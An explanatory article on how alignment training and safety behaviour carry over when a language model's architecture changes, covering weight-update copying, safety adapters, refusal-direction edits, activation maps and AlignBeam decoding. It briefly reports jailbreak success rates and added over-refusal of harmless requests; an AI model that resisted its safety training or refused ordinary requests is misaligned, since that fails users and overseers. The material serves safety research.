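# How alignment training carries over when a language model's architecture changes

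## What an architecture change is, and what alignment training produces

A language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. These probabilities depend on the network's architecture, which is its fixed design (the types of layer, their shapes and their connections), and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Alignment training changes the weights so that the model behaves as its developers intend, for example by following instructions and refusing certain requests. Developers also change architectures from one model to the next, often so that processing long texts takes less computation. They then have to work out how much of the earlier alignment work they can reuse.

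### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers start with random weights and adjust them to improve the network's predictions of the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions as an assistant would. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process unusually fully, because the Allen Institute for AI released the model family's data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The developers pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued on 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics and code, and finished with 50 billion tokens of long documents for the version with 7 billion weights. The middle phase deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. A base model is therefore one that has not yet gone through any alignment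 stage, though it may already have been trained on text that resembles an assistant's answers.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and its recipe is the data, stages, algorithms and settings used. The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text is now a prompt followed by a good answer. The data are on-policy if the model being trained wrote the answers, and off-policy if another model did.

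Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to one prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a response, $\pi_{ref}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from the start of the stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training holds the model to that copy. The loss falls when the model has raised the preferred response, relative to the copy, by more than the rejected one.

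An older method with the same goal uses a reward model. People compare responses, and developers train a second network to give the preferred ones higher scores. The main model then writes responses, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often check the answer, so no reward model is needed. One common RL algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and rewards each based on how its score compares with the group's average.

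Developers vary the order of the training stages. Olmo 3's two main variants go through SFT, then DPO, then RL, while a research variant applies RL directly to the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released checkpoints of another open model, Apertus 1.5, which goes through RL before DPO and ends with an alignment stage. Most recipes have no separate alignment stage and put examples of refusals in the same mixture as examples of algebra. This makes it hard to separate the alignment training from the rest of the recipe.

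### What the training leaves behind

A finished post-training run leaves six products that a developer might take to the next model.

| Product | What it consists of | Does it depend on the network's shape? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight update | The fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, also called a diff vector | Yes, number by number |
| Training data | Prompts, example responses, preference pairs | No, it is text |
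| Reward model | A second network that scores responses | Only on the shape of its own network |
| Algorithm with its settings | Training code, learning rates, batch sizes, $\beta$ | The method sometimes, the settings often |
| Behaviour specification | A written description of how the model should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec | No, it is text |
| Evaluations | Test prompts and scoring rules | No, though the software that runs them may |

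Of the things alignment training produces, the weight update can be used with the fewest architectures. It is a difference $\Delta W = W_{aligned} - W_{base}$, and it can be added to another base model only where that model has a matrix of the same dimensions in the same place. If a new design replaces a layer with one of another type, the sum is undefined. Even when the shapes match, experiments are needed to determine whether adding the update does anything useful.

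Text is much easier to reuse with a new architecture. The software project *dLLM* (2026) turned Qwen3-0.6B, a small left-to-right model, into a chatbot that generates text by an entirely different method. It used public SFT collections such as Tulu 3, which other researchers had assembled for left-to-right models, and the data needed no conversion. However, data that were on-policy for the old model are off-policy for the new one, because a different network wrote them.

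A reward model reads text and returns a number, so it can score the output of any architecture. Some current training recipes produce no separate reward model to reuse. For tasks that a program cannot check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the conventional reward model with the model being trained, which grades responses against written rubrics and improves at both grading and answering through RL. A developer who later replaces that model can keep the rubrics but has no grader separate from the old model.

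Alignment training settings suit a particular base model. *WildTrace* (2026) describes post-training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with a typical set: two passes over the SFT data at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, one pass of DPO at 1 × 10⁻⁶ with $\beta$ at 5, then 450 steps of GRPO with groups of eight. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the previous Olmo model needed significantly higher learning rates than the recipe written for Meta's Llama 3.1. Both models are conventional networks of broadly the same design, so a setting can fail to carry over even when the architecture hardly changes.

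### Architecture changes, from small to large

The zero point of the scale is continued pretraining with the same architecture, as in the later phases of Olmo 3's pretraining. Training starts from the existing weights and changes their values, but every weight tensor keeps its shape.

The next larger change is to the attention mechanism, the part of a layer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens and takes a weighted sum of their values. The model has to keep these keys and values in memory, so the memory needed grows with the length of the text. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* reduce this memory by alternating two kinds of layer. One kind compresses the stored entries fourfold and uses only a selection of them for each query, while the other compresses them 128-fold and uses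 them all. The successor model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reduces memory further by having several layers share one compressed store. It also splits its 40 layers into two halves, and the upper half computes its long-range keys and values from the output of the lower half.

A larger change replaces most of the attention layers with recurrent ones, which gives a hybrid model. A recurrent layer keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at each token. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, built a 7-billion-weight model that follows Olmo 3 closely except that three layers in every four are of a recurrent type named Gated DeltaNet. Each part of such a layer stores a matrix $S$ and computes

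$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\alpha_t\,(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

where $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are again the query, key and value of token $t$, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes afresh for each token (this $\beta_t$ has nothing to do with the one in DPO). The factor $\alpha_t$ fades the old contents, the bracket alters whatever the matrix held under the current key, and the last term writes in the new value. The query then reads the result. However long the text grows, one such layer takes about 1 MiB of memory, against 16 MiB for the attention layer that it replaces, which looks back over a window of 4,096 tokens. Hybrids have spread quickly. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, an account by a member of the Olmo team, names Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear as users of Gated DeltaNet, and IBM's Granite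 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano as users of Mamba, an older recurrent design.

The move from a dense to a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model changes the other half of the layer, the feed-forward part that processes each token by itself. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. An MoE model has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. In the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, a typical layer sends each token to six of 256 such experts, plus one that all tokens share, and 13 billion of the model's 284 billion weights are active for each token. Meta currently offers both designs. Muse Glimmer is a dense model with 30 billion weights, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), and Muse Spark has 816 billion weights with 42 billion active at a time, according to NDTV's *Meta Releases Open-Weight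 Muse Spark Model For Coding, Agentic Tasks*. Routing matters for alignment because a fine-tuning example reaches only the experts that the router selects for its tokens.

The largest change is to a diffusion language model, which starts from a block of masked or noisy tokens and fills it in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. The prediction at each position can depend on the tokens on both sides. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) presents a version of Google's Gemma 4 that refines 256 tokens at once.

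This ordering is rough, and the steps combine: Nemotron 3 Nano is a hybrid and an MoE model together. Nor does the size of a change predict which product of alignment will break. A hybrid leaves the weight update with nowhere to go in most of its layers, yet it still writes one token after another, so DPO and RL apply to it as they stand. With diffusion it is closer to the reverse. The network can keep most of its layers, but the mathematics of post-training runs into trouble. A left-to-right model gives the probability of a whole response exactly, as the product of its token probabilities:

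$$\pi(y|x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The DPO formula contains that quantity, and so do the standard RL algorithms. For diffusion models, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains, it is intractable. SFT goes through with a changed loss, while RL needs an estimate in place of the exact value. (Models that can fill in tokens in any order are a partial exception, since an exact one-pass method exists for them.)

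### New base models, conversions and re-tuning

A developer can make a model with a new architecture in two ways. One is to pretrain a new base model from random weights, as the Olmo Hybrid and DeepSeek-V4 teams did. The other is conversion, which means changing a trained model's architecture, keeping most of its weights and training it a little further. DiffusionGemma was made this way, with under a tenth of the training tokens used for Gemma 4. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) reports converting left-to-right models with up to 100 billion weights into diffusion models.

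The two routes pose different problems for alignment. A converted model may inherit behaviour from its parent. DiffusionGemma, for instance, keeps Gemma 4's ability to reason at length before it answers, but this is a capability and doesn't show whether refusals carry over. A newly pretrained model retains nothing from earlier alignment training, whatever its architecture, so its developers must repeat that training. It is unclear whether the old method will work unchanged.

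Re-tuning has three degrees: re-running repeats the recipe unchanged, adjusting keeps the method but changes the data or settings, and redesigning replaces the method. Projects tend to mix them. Merrill and colleagues reused Olmo 3's data for instruction SFT and DPO exactly, which is close to re-running, but adjusted an earlier stage by adding examples of tool use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the same sequence of algorithms as its predecessor, *DeepSeek-V4*, with all the substantive changes in the data. That is also adjusting, even though the attention layers were considerably rebuilt. *DeepSeek-V4* kept most of the previous model's pipeline but redesigned part of it, replacing one RL stage with on-policy distillation, in which a single model writes responses and training pulls its token probabilities towards those of several specialist models.

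In that last case, the new attention mechanism and the new training method appeared together, but nothing in the sequence of events shows that one required the other. The RL stage of a diffusion model does need a new method, because of the missing probability.

The same caution applies to nearly every comparison between successive model generations. V4.1-Flash has a different attention design from the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, but it also has a larger main network (552 billion weights, up from 284 billion) and accepts images as well as text. It was pretrained on more data (45 trillion tokens, up from 32 trillion), and its post-training data changed too. If the newer model refused more or fewer requests than the older one, any of these changes could be the reason.

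Olmo Hybrid is valuable because its developers tried to keep everything except the architecture the same. Some details still changed, such as the number of attention heads and the batch size in the middle phase of pretraining, but comparing it with Olmo 3 isolates the effect of architecture far better than comparing generations of commercial models. Interconnects reports that the team's earlier training recipes had worked on new base models with little change, but gave mixed results on the hybrid. Those results cover knowledge, reasoning, coding and chat. Merrill and colleagues state that they did not consider the switch's implications for safety.

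## Copying the fine-tuning update to a new model

The cheapest way to reuse alignment work is to take the old model's weight update, or diff vector, and add it to the new base model:

$$W^{new}_{aligned} \approx W^{new}_{base} + \left(W^{old}_{aligned} - W^{old}_{base}\right)$$

This takes one subtraction and one addition per weight, and no training. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried it on several open models. The formula rests on the assumption that the same or similar fine-tuning would change both base models in nearly the same way:

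$$W^{old}_{aligned} - W^{old}_{base} \approx W^{new}_{aligned} - W^{new}_{base}$$

That condition is hard to meet because it applies to individual weights rather than to behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples can learn to refuse the same requests through quite different changes to their weights. Copying the update from one to the other would then fail, even though both models would be well aligned.

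### Transfers between neighbouring versions

The main test used the 8-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1. Meta released each as a base model and a post-trained model called Instruct. Lin and colleagues added the 3.0 update to the 3.1 base model, and the 3.1 update to the 3.0 base model. The scores below are percentages on IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (exam questions across many subjects).

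| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 34.5 | 55.6 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 update | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.0 base + 3.1 update | 76.6 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 70.0 |

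Copying the old update raised the new base model's IFEval score by 46.9 points, slightly above the score of Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1. In the conference version of the paper, Lin and colleagues also report a gain of 15.7 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

On most of these tests, the score depends more on the update than on the base model. On MATH, the new base model with the old update scores 29.9, close to the old Instruct model (28.8) and far from the new one (50.3). The old base model with the new update scores 44.7. So a developer who copies an old update gets roughly the results of the old recipe and misses any later improvements to it. This may suit someone who wants to preserve a behaviour, but the old recipe's mistakes presumably carry over too.

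The same holds for an update that adds a skill to an already aligned model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala and added each update to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a multilingual version of MMLU, the Turkish score rose from 27.7 to 43.2, the same score as the fine-tuned 3.0 model, and the Malagasy score rose from 27.6 to 32.3. In Sinhala, Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the fine-tuned 3.0 model, and the update lowered its score slightly, from 33.0 to 32.3.

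One might expect some stages of alignment training to copy better than others. Tülu 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute post-trained from the Llama 3.1 base, makes this testable because there is a checkpoint after each stage. Lin and colleagues subtracted the Llama 3.1 base from each checkpoint and added the result to the Llama 3.0 base:

| Last stage in the update | IFEval: original Tülu | IFEval: Llama 3.0 + update | GSM8K: original Tülu | GSM8K: Llama 3.0 + update |
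|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.0 | 69.1 | 76.2 | 71.8 |
| DPO | 81.7 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 81.1 |
| RL with checkable answers | 81.5 | 82.4 | 87.9 | 85.1 |
| GRPO (Tülu 3.1) | 84.1 | 82.6 | 89.9 | 85.8 |

Each stage's update transferred with little or no loss. However, the updates are cumulative, so the DPO row also includes the SFT changes, and nobody copied the RL changes alone. The table supports the conclusion that the extra gain from DPO (about ten points on IFEval in the original) and the smaller gain from RL in mathematics both carry over.

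A second series applied updates from the finished 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, to earlier checkpoints from its own pretraining. With the full update, a checkpoint from late in pretraining rose from 16.1 to 72.1 on IFEval, compared with 75.6 for the finished Instruct model. A checkpoint from the end of the first pretraining phase rose from 15.7 to 68.3, but it reached only 40.2 on GSM8K, compared with 85.3 for the finished model. The update lowered a very weak checkpoint's MMLU score from 25.0, the score expected from guessing, to 1.4, presumably because the model stopped producing answers in a form that the scorer could read.

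These results all concern capability. IFEval comes closest to measuring alignment, because it tests instruction following, which the base models largely lack and post-training adds. Llama 3.0 Instruct's update also contains whatever taught the model to refuse harmful requests, so refusals plausibly transferred too. But Lin and colleagues did not test the merged models on harmful requests.

### How close the two models must be

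Llama 3.0 and 3.1 are easy cases because their base models score within two points of each other on every test in the table. Lin and colleagues looked for where copying stops working by using five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2: three from the first phase, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps, and two from 6,000 and 12,000 steps into the second phase, when the training text included more mathematics and science. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then copied each update to every other checkpoint.

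The last checkpoint scores 65.5 on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 75.5 after its own fine-tuning. Applying the fine-tuning update from the nearest checkpoint instead raises the score to 77.1, and applying the one from the end of the first phase raises it to 70.3. The two earliest updates lower it from 65.5 to 17.3 and 19.6. Second-phase updates do not help the first-phase checkpoints.

These five models are checkpoints from a single pretraining run, so they share an architecture and a random initialization. They also all went through the same fine-tuning. Even so, the assumption behind the formula fails if the checkpoints are too far apart in the run.

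Lin and colleagues explain the pattern by linear connectivity. The weights of a model with eight billion weights are a point in a space with eight billion dimensions, and one can draw a straight line between two such points:

$$W(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,W_{a} + \lambda\,W_{b}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Two models are linearly connected if every network on the straight line between their weights works about as well as the two at its ends. Such models share a region of weight space in which a given change to the weights has similar effects everywhere, so an update made to one is useful for the other. Updates helped when transferred among the three first-phase checkpoints or between the two second-phase checkpoints, but transfers between the groups mostly failed, which fits this idea. However, the linear connection is inferred from which transfers worked, since Lin and colleagues do not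 measure how well the networks along the line work.

The strength of the base model makes these results harder to interpret. The first-phase checkpoints are weak at mathematics, and even an update from their own group recovered only part of what direct fine-tuning achieved (39.8 against 60.4 in the best case). Lin and colleagues conclude that a base model must reach some level of capability before it can use a copied update. Capability can't be the only factor, though, because the early updates damaged the strongest checkpoint most. A badly matched update does no lasting harm if the developer fine-tunes afterwards, and starting from a copied update can save computation.

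Results from a smaller kind of update point the same way. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix $W$, learns two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, and adds their product to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an inner dimension of 16, the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The product $BA$ is a compressed diff vector. Researchers have devised methods such as CrossLoRA and ProLoRA to fit an adapter made for one base model to another. *On the Importance of Trivial Baselines*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared these methods with copying the adapter unchanged and found that copying consistently worked better. The elaborate methods seem to solve the wrong problem, because success depended on how similar the two base models' weights were, and changing the adapter does not change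 that.

In *On the Importance of Trivial Baselines*, the ability to answer multiple-choice questions mostly survived copying the update, but translation, which requires the model to write many tokens in a row, got substantially worse. This seems to conflict with the Llama results, where the model did well even though it also had to write out its reasoning. The difference is probably that the two Llama versions are unusually similar. This matters for alignment because a refusal, or a careful answer to a delicate question, is also written text, so a developer who checks a copied update with multiple-choice questions could miss the damage. The paper covers science questions and translation and describes no test of safety behaviour.

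### Why the copied numbers end up in the wrong place

A toy network shows what goes wrong when the update is copied between models whose weights have diverged or never had a common starting point. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first input is 1 if a request concerns cooking, and the second is 1 if it concerns weapons. The network complies if its output score is positive and refuses if it is negative.

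In the old base model, hidden unit 1 responds to cooking and hidden unit 2 to weapons, and the score is

$$y = 3h_1 + 2h_2$$

so the model complies with both requests, with scores of 3 and 2. In the new base model the units have changed places. Unit 1 responds to weapons, unit 2 responds to cooking, and the score is $y = 2h_1 + 3h_2$. A cooking request still gets 3 and a weapons request still gets 2. No test of the two networks' behaviour could tell them apart.

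Now suppose that alignment training changes the old model's output weights from $(3, 2)$ to $(3, -2)$, which makes it refuse weapons requests. The diff vector is $(0, -4)$. Adding this to the new model's output weights gives

$$(2, 3) + (0, -4) = (2, -1)$$

The update was meant for the unit that detects weapons, but in the new model that position belongs to the unit that detects cooking.

| Network | Cooking request | Weapons request |
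|---|---|---|
| Old base, or new base | 3 | 2 |
| Old base after alignment training | 3 | −2 |
| New base + copied update | −1 | 2 |
| New base + update with its entries swapped | 3 | −2 |

The copied update produces a model that refuses to discuss cooking and helps with weapons. Swapping the update's two entries before copying it would have given the right result.

The example also shows what it means for two models not to be linearly connected. The old and new base models behave identically, but the network halfway between them can't distinguish the two topics. Each of its hidden units responds half to cooking and half to weapons, and both output weights are 2.5, so the score is 2.5 for either request.

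Ten hidden units can be put in 3,628,800 different orders, and a layer of a language model has thousands of units, with a separate ordering in each layer. The random starting weights and the course of training determine which unit does which job. Continued pretraining begins with the old assignment and changes it gradually, which is why copying the update can work between nearby checkpoints. Nothing in a fresh pretraining run makes it arrive at the same assignment. Lin and colleagues cite Git Re-Basin, a method that tries to correct for this by searching for the reordering that best matches two networks before merging them. In large models trained on different data, though, the units may not correspond one to one in any order.

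Copying the update can become unreliable even when the architecture stays the same. Pretraining the same design a second time would probably be enough to break it. Lin and colleagues' results don't contradict this, since the OLMo checkpoints started from the same random weights and the two Llama base models behave almost alike.

A change in the shape of the network adds a more basic obstacle. If the new toy network had three hidden units, its output weights would be a list of three numbers, and there is no such thing as the sum of $(0, -4)$ and a list of three. One could add a zero to the update to make the lengths match, but then someone would have to decide which of the three units gets the −4, and nothing in the old model answers that. For the recurrent layers of Olmo Hybrid, Olmo 3 has no update to offer. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the update for a single feed-forward network would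 have to find its place among, say, 256 experts. Parts of the new network may still have matching shapes, but after fresh pretraining the matching parts have the toy network's problem. (Conversion is another matter, since it starts from the old weights.)

### Safety updates between models of the same shape

The experiments so far measured capability. Two others moved something meant specifically for safety, and both depend on matching shapes.

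Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, address a problem close to the one here. Developers often fine-tune an aligned model for a narrow task, and this weakens its refusals even if the task is harmless. Instead of repeating the safety training each time, Wang and colleagues make a safety adapter once and attach it to each fine-tuned version. They take an aligned model and a copy whose safety they have deliberately degraded, then train a LoRA adapter that makes the degraded copy respond to harmful requests as the aligned model does. They keep the adapter only in those layers that react more strongly to harmful prompts than to ordinary ones. For each new fine-tuned version the adapter stays frozen, apart from one number per layer that sets its strength:

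$$W'_\ell = W_\ell + \alpha_\ell\,\Delta W_\ell$$

A handful of examples is enough to fit the $\alpha_\ell$. Wang and colleagues did this for five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights and four tasks, such as sorting news articles. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded by 7.7 percentage points on average, and the adapter then lowered it by 11.5 points, with task accuracy nearly unchanged. The benefit varied a lot between models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B fine-tuned on news, the success rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 68 to 39 percent. For Llama-3-8B, the average reduction was only 3 to 8 points depending on the task, and about a third of harmful requests still succeeded.

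This is direct evidence that a safety update can keep working when the weights around it change, although a short fine-tuning run changed them only modestly. Each of the five models had its own adapter, and Wang and colleagues restrict reuse to what they call an architecture-compatible model family. Even within that family, the adapter needed some recalibration for each new version.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, went one step further and moved a safety edit between two models of different sizes. What they moved is much smaller than a diff vector. They run a model on 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, record the activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction $s$ that corresponds roughly to "this is a request to refuse". They scale it to length one,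 which gives $\hat{s}$, and write it into every matrix that adds to the activations:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^\top$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the average row of $W$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The edit pushes the model's activations towards refusal.

The direction has as many entries as the model's hidden width, which is the length of the vector passed between layers, so it can be transferred only between models of the same width. Abu Shairah and colleagues swapped the directions of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, which have the same width. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks, or prompts written to get around a model's refusals, that succeeded in each of two collections.

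| Model | Attack set | No edit | Own direction | Other model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAN | 32.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | WildJailbreak | 81.2 | 43.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DAN | 42.0 | 21.7 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | WildJailbreak | 83.3 | 72.6 | 76.9 |

A direction taken from another model helped both models, and on WildJailbreak the smaller model did better with the larger model's direction than with its own. Scores on six general tests fell by about two points at most.

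This is surprising given the toy network. If the two models' activations were numbered independently, a direction from one should be meaningless in the other. Either the two Qwen models are more closely related than their sizes suggest, or part of the effect does not depend on the exact direction. The comparison has no control using a random direction of the same length, which would help decide between these explanations. There is some evidence against the second. In models that other developers had fine-tuned to comply with everything, Abu Shairah and colleagues also tried directions extracted without first prompting the model to refuse. In three out of four models, these directions made refusals of plain harmful requests rarer, so pushing the activations in an arbitrary direction does not reliably produce the effect.

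Both Qwen models had also gone through safety training before the swap, so the borrowed direction strengthened an existing tendency to refuse. A new base model may have little of this tendency.

### Translating between models of different shapes

Where the shapes differ, a developer can try to translate what one model computes into the other model's terms. The simplest translation is a linear map. Feed the same text to both models, collect the activations of the old model in a matrix $A_{old}$ and those of the new one in $A_{new}$, and find the matrix $M$ that best turns one into the other:

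$$\min_M \; \lVert A_{old}M - A_{new}\rVert^2 + \mu\lVert M\rVert^2$$

The second term, which distinguishes ridge regression from ordinary regression, keeps the entries of $M$ small. Since $M$ can be rectangular, the two models can have different widths. The fit also accounts for differences in how the models number their units. In the toy network, $M$ is, apart from slight shrinkage, the matrix that swaps the two units. Applying it to the update $(0, -4)$ gives $(-4, 0)$, the correct update.

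Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, used such maps between two families of hybrid models, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H. Different companies trained the two families independently, and their recurrent layers are of different types (Gated DeltaNet in Qwen, Mamba-2 in Granite). In the lookup task, the prompt lists eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and then asks for the value of one key. Zeng and colleagues found that one block of recurrent layers identifies which key the question is about, and that an attention layer then uses this signal to fetch the answer.

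They gave both models the same list but asked different questions, and moved the signal from one model to the other through the linear map. In the smaller pair, with about a billion weights each, the receiving model answered the other model's question in 98 percent of cases when the signal went from Qwen to Granite, and in 91 percent the other way. They then replaced the whole block in one model with the block from the other, again joined by linear maps and with no change to either model's weights. The smaller Granite model got 92 percent of lookups right with Qwen's block in place, compared with 1 percent with no block there. With a plain linear layer in the same place it got 24 percent, so the borrowed block was doing real work. The larger pair was less even. Qwen's block restored the 7-billion-weight Granite model to 94 percent, but Granite's blocks brought the 9-billion-weight Qwen model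 only to 46 percent, when the intact model scores 75 and the model without the block scores 35. (Zeng and colleagues took the reading for the larger Qwen model halfway through the network, because its later layers can repair the damage.)

The result from Zeng and colleagues is the strongest sign that independently trained networks of different design can share an internal signal. The signal they transferred identified which entry a question asks about, and they did not test any safety behaviour, such as declining to help with a weapon. The experiment also relied on both models already being able to do lookups, which let the receiving model use the signal. A new base model has had no alignment training, so its later layers may not respond to a translated refusal direction by refusing. None of the work described here has fitted a map between two architectures and used it to transfer a safety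 direction.

A more ambitious form of translation trains the new model to match the old one's activations. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2026) aims to move knowledge between models of different sizes, starting from the premise that reusing layer weights directly works poorly when the models differ in architecture. The method picks one relevant layer in the source model for each layer of the target and translates its activations into the target's space. It then trains the target's layers one at a time, from input to output, to produce activations like the translated ones. At the output, the target also learns to match the source's token probabilities. Gu and colleagues report success on four benchmarks and describe no safety test. Because the target's weights change through training, the method is closer to teaching a new model from an old one's outputs than to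 copying.

The remaining approach leaves the weights of both models alone and combines what they write. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call their version AlignBeam. A small aligned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, runs alongside the model that needs safer behaviour, and for the first few tokens of each response the method mixes their next-token probabilities:

$$P_{mixed}(d) \propto \alpha\,P_{aligned}(s) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{new}(d)$$

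The models may split text into tokens differently, so the method turns each of the aligned model's 50 most likely tokens $s$ into text and looks for the token $d$ that stands for the same text in the other model's vocabulary. About 12 percent have no single equivalent when the models come from different families, and by default the method drops them. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, it mixes the first six tokens for three candidate responses, lets the new model finish each one alone, and has a small judge model choose the safest. Six tokens can be enough because a model that has begun with an apology usually goes on to refuse. One exception was a mathematics model that began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer, until Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 tokens.

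In safety tests across model families, the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion weights went from refusing 17.5 percent of AdvBench's harmful requests to refusing 94.4 percent. The average over five models rose from 38.1 to 91.5 percent. These figures count a response as a refusal if it contains one of 22 phrases such as "I cannot". On WildJailbreak, whose prompts hide the harmful request in longer text, the average rose only from 19.5 to 21.0 percent.

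The drawback is over-refusal, since the new model inherits the aligned model's caution. With the Llama base model, refusals rose from 11.0 to 22.3 percent on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious. On XSTest they rose from 5.6 to 40.0 percent, though XSTest mixes safe and unsafe prompts, so some of those refusals may have been correct. The default setting also takes about five times as much computation as running the model alone.

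It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the aligned model. When Chawla and colleagues replaced it with an unaligned model of the same size, roughly half of the gain remained, which they attributed to the search over several candidates. As with the LoRA adapters, a simple baseline was hard to beat. Forcing a fixed opening onto every response did slightly better on AdvBench (97.7 percent), with only slightly more refusals on OR-Bench-Hard (23.7 percent).

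The tests cover transfer between vocabularies and model families, but not larger architecture changes, because all the models are conventional left-to-right transformers. In principle AlignBeam should work with a hybrid or mixture-of-experts model, because it needs only next-token probabilities. A diffusion language model, which fills in many positions at once, would need a different mixing rule. In every case the new model itself remains as unaligned as before, so its behaviour reverts as soon as someone runs it without its companion.

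## Applying the same training recipe to a changed architecture

When a developer cannot copy the weight update to a new base model, they can still re-run the recipe that produced it. This takes far more compute than adding the update to the new model's weights, but the two models' weights don't need to have matching shapes. Two developers have tried it while holding most other things fixed. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) applied most of the Olmo 3 recipe to Olmo Hybrid and got uneven results. DeepSeek applied the recipe of its V3.1-Terminus model to a version with a different attention mechanism and got nearly the same scores. Both comparisons cover capability and, to a lesser extent, how highly people or judge models rate the answers, but neither tests refusals.

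### Olmo Hybrid after each stage

Olmo Hybrid, which has recurrent layers where Olmo 3 has sliding-window attention, was a slightly better base model. Merrill and colleagues report that it scored 70.0 to Olmo 3's 66.2 on multiple-choice science questions, 55.1 to 54.6 on mathematics, and 65.2 to 64.0 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles. If the same training recipe worked equally well on both models, the hybrid should have remained slightly ahead.

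Ai2 ran three stages of training. Think SFT used 2.9 million examples, many with long reasoning written out before the answer. Instruct SFT used 2.2 million examples with direct answers, and DPO used about 260,000 preference pairs. The table gives scores after each stage. AIME is a mathematics competition, IFBench is a harder test similar to IFEval, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a reference model's.

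| Test | Think SFT: Olmo 3 | Think SFT: Hybrid | Instruct SFT: Olmo 3 | Instruct SFT: Hybrid | DPO: Olmo 3 | DPO: Hybrid | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9 | 80.5 | 67.1 | 71.9 | 69.1 | 73.6 | +4.5 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 47.0 | 30.0 | 36.8 | 37.9 | 38.0 | +0.1 |
| BBH | 84.1 | 84.6 | 51.0 | 47.3 | 69.3 | 57.3 | −12.0 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 93.8 | 65.1 | 66.7 | 79.6 | 72.9 | −6.7 |
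| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 66.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 10.1 | −13.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 55.2 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 20.4 | 10.2 | −10.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 65.5 | 20.0 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 22.0 | +3.2 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 80.4 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 80.5 | −1.5 |
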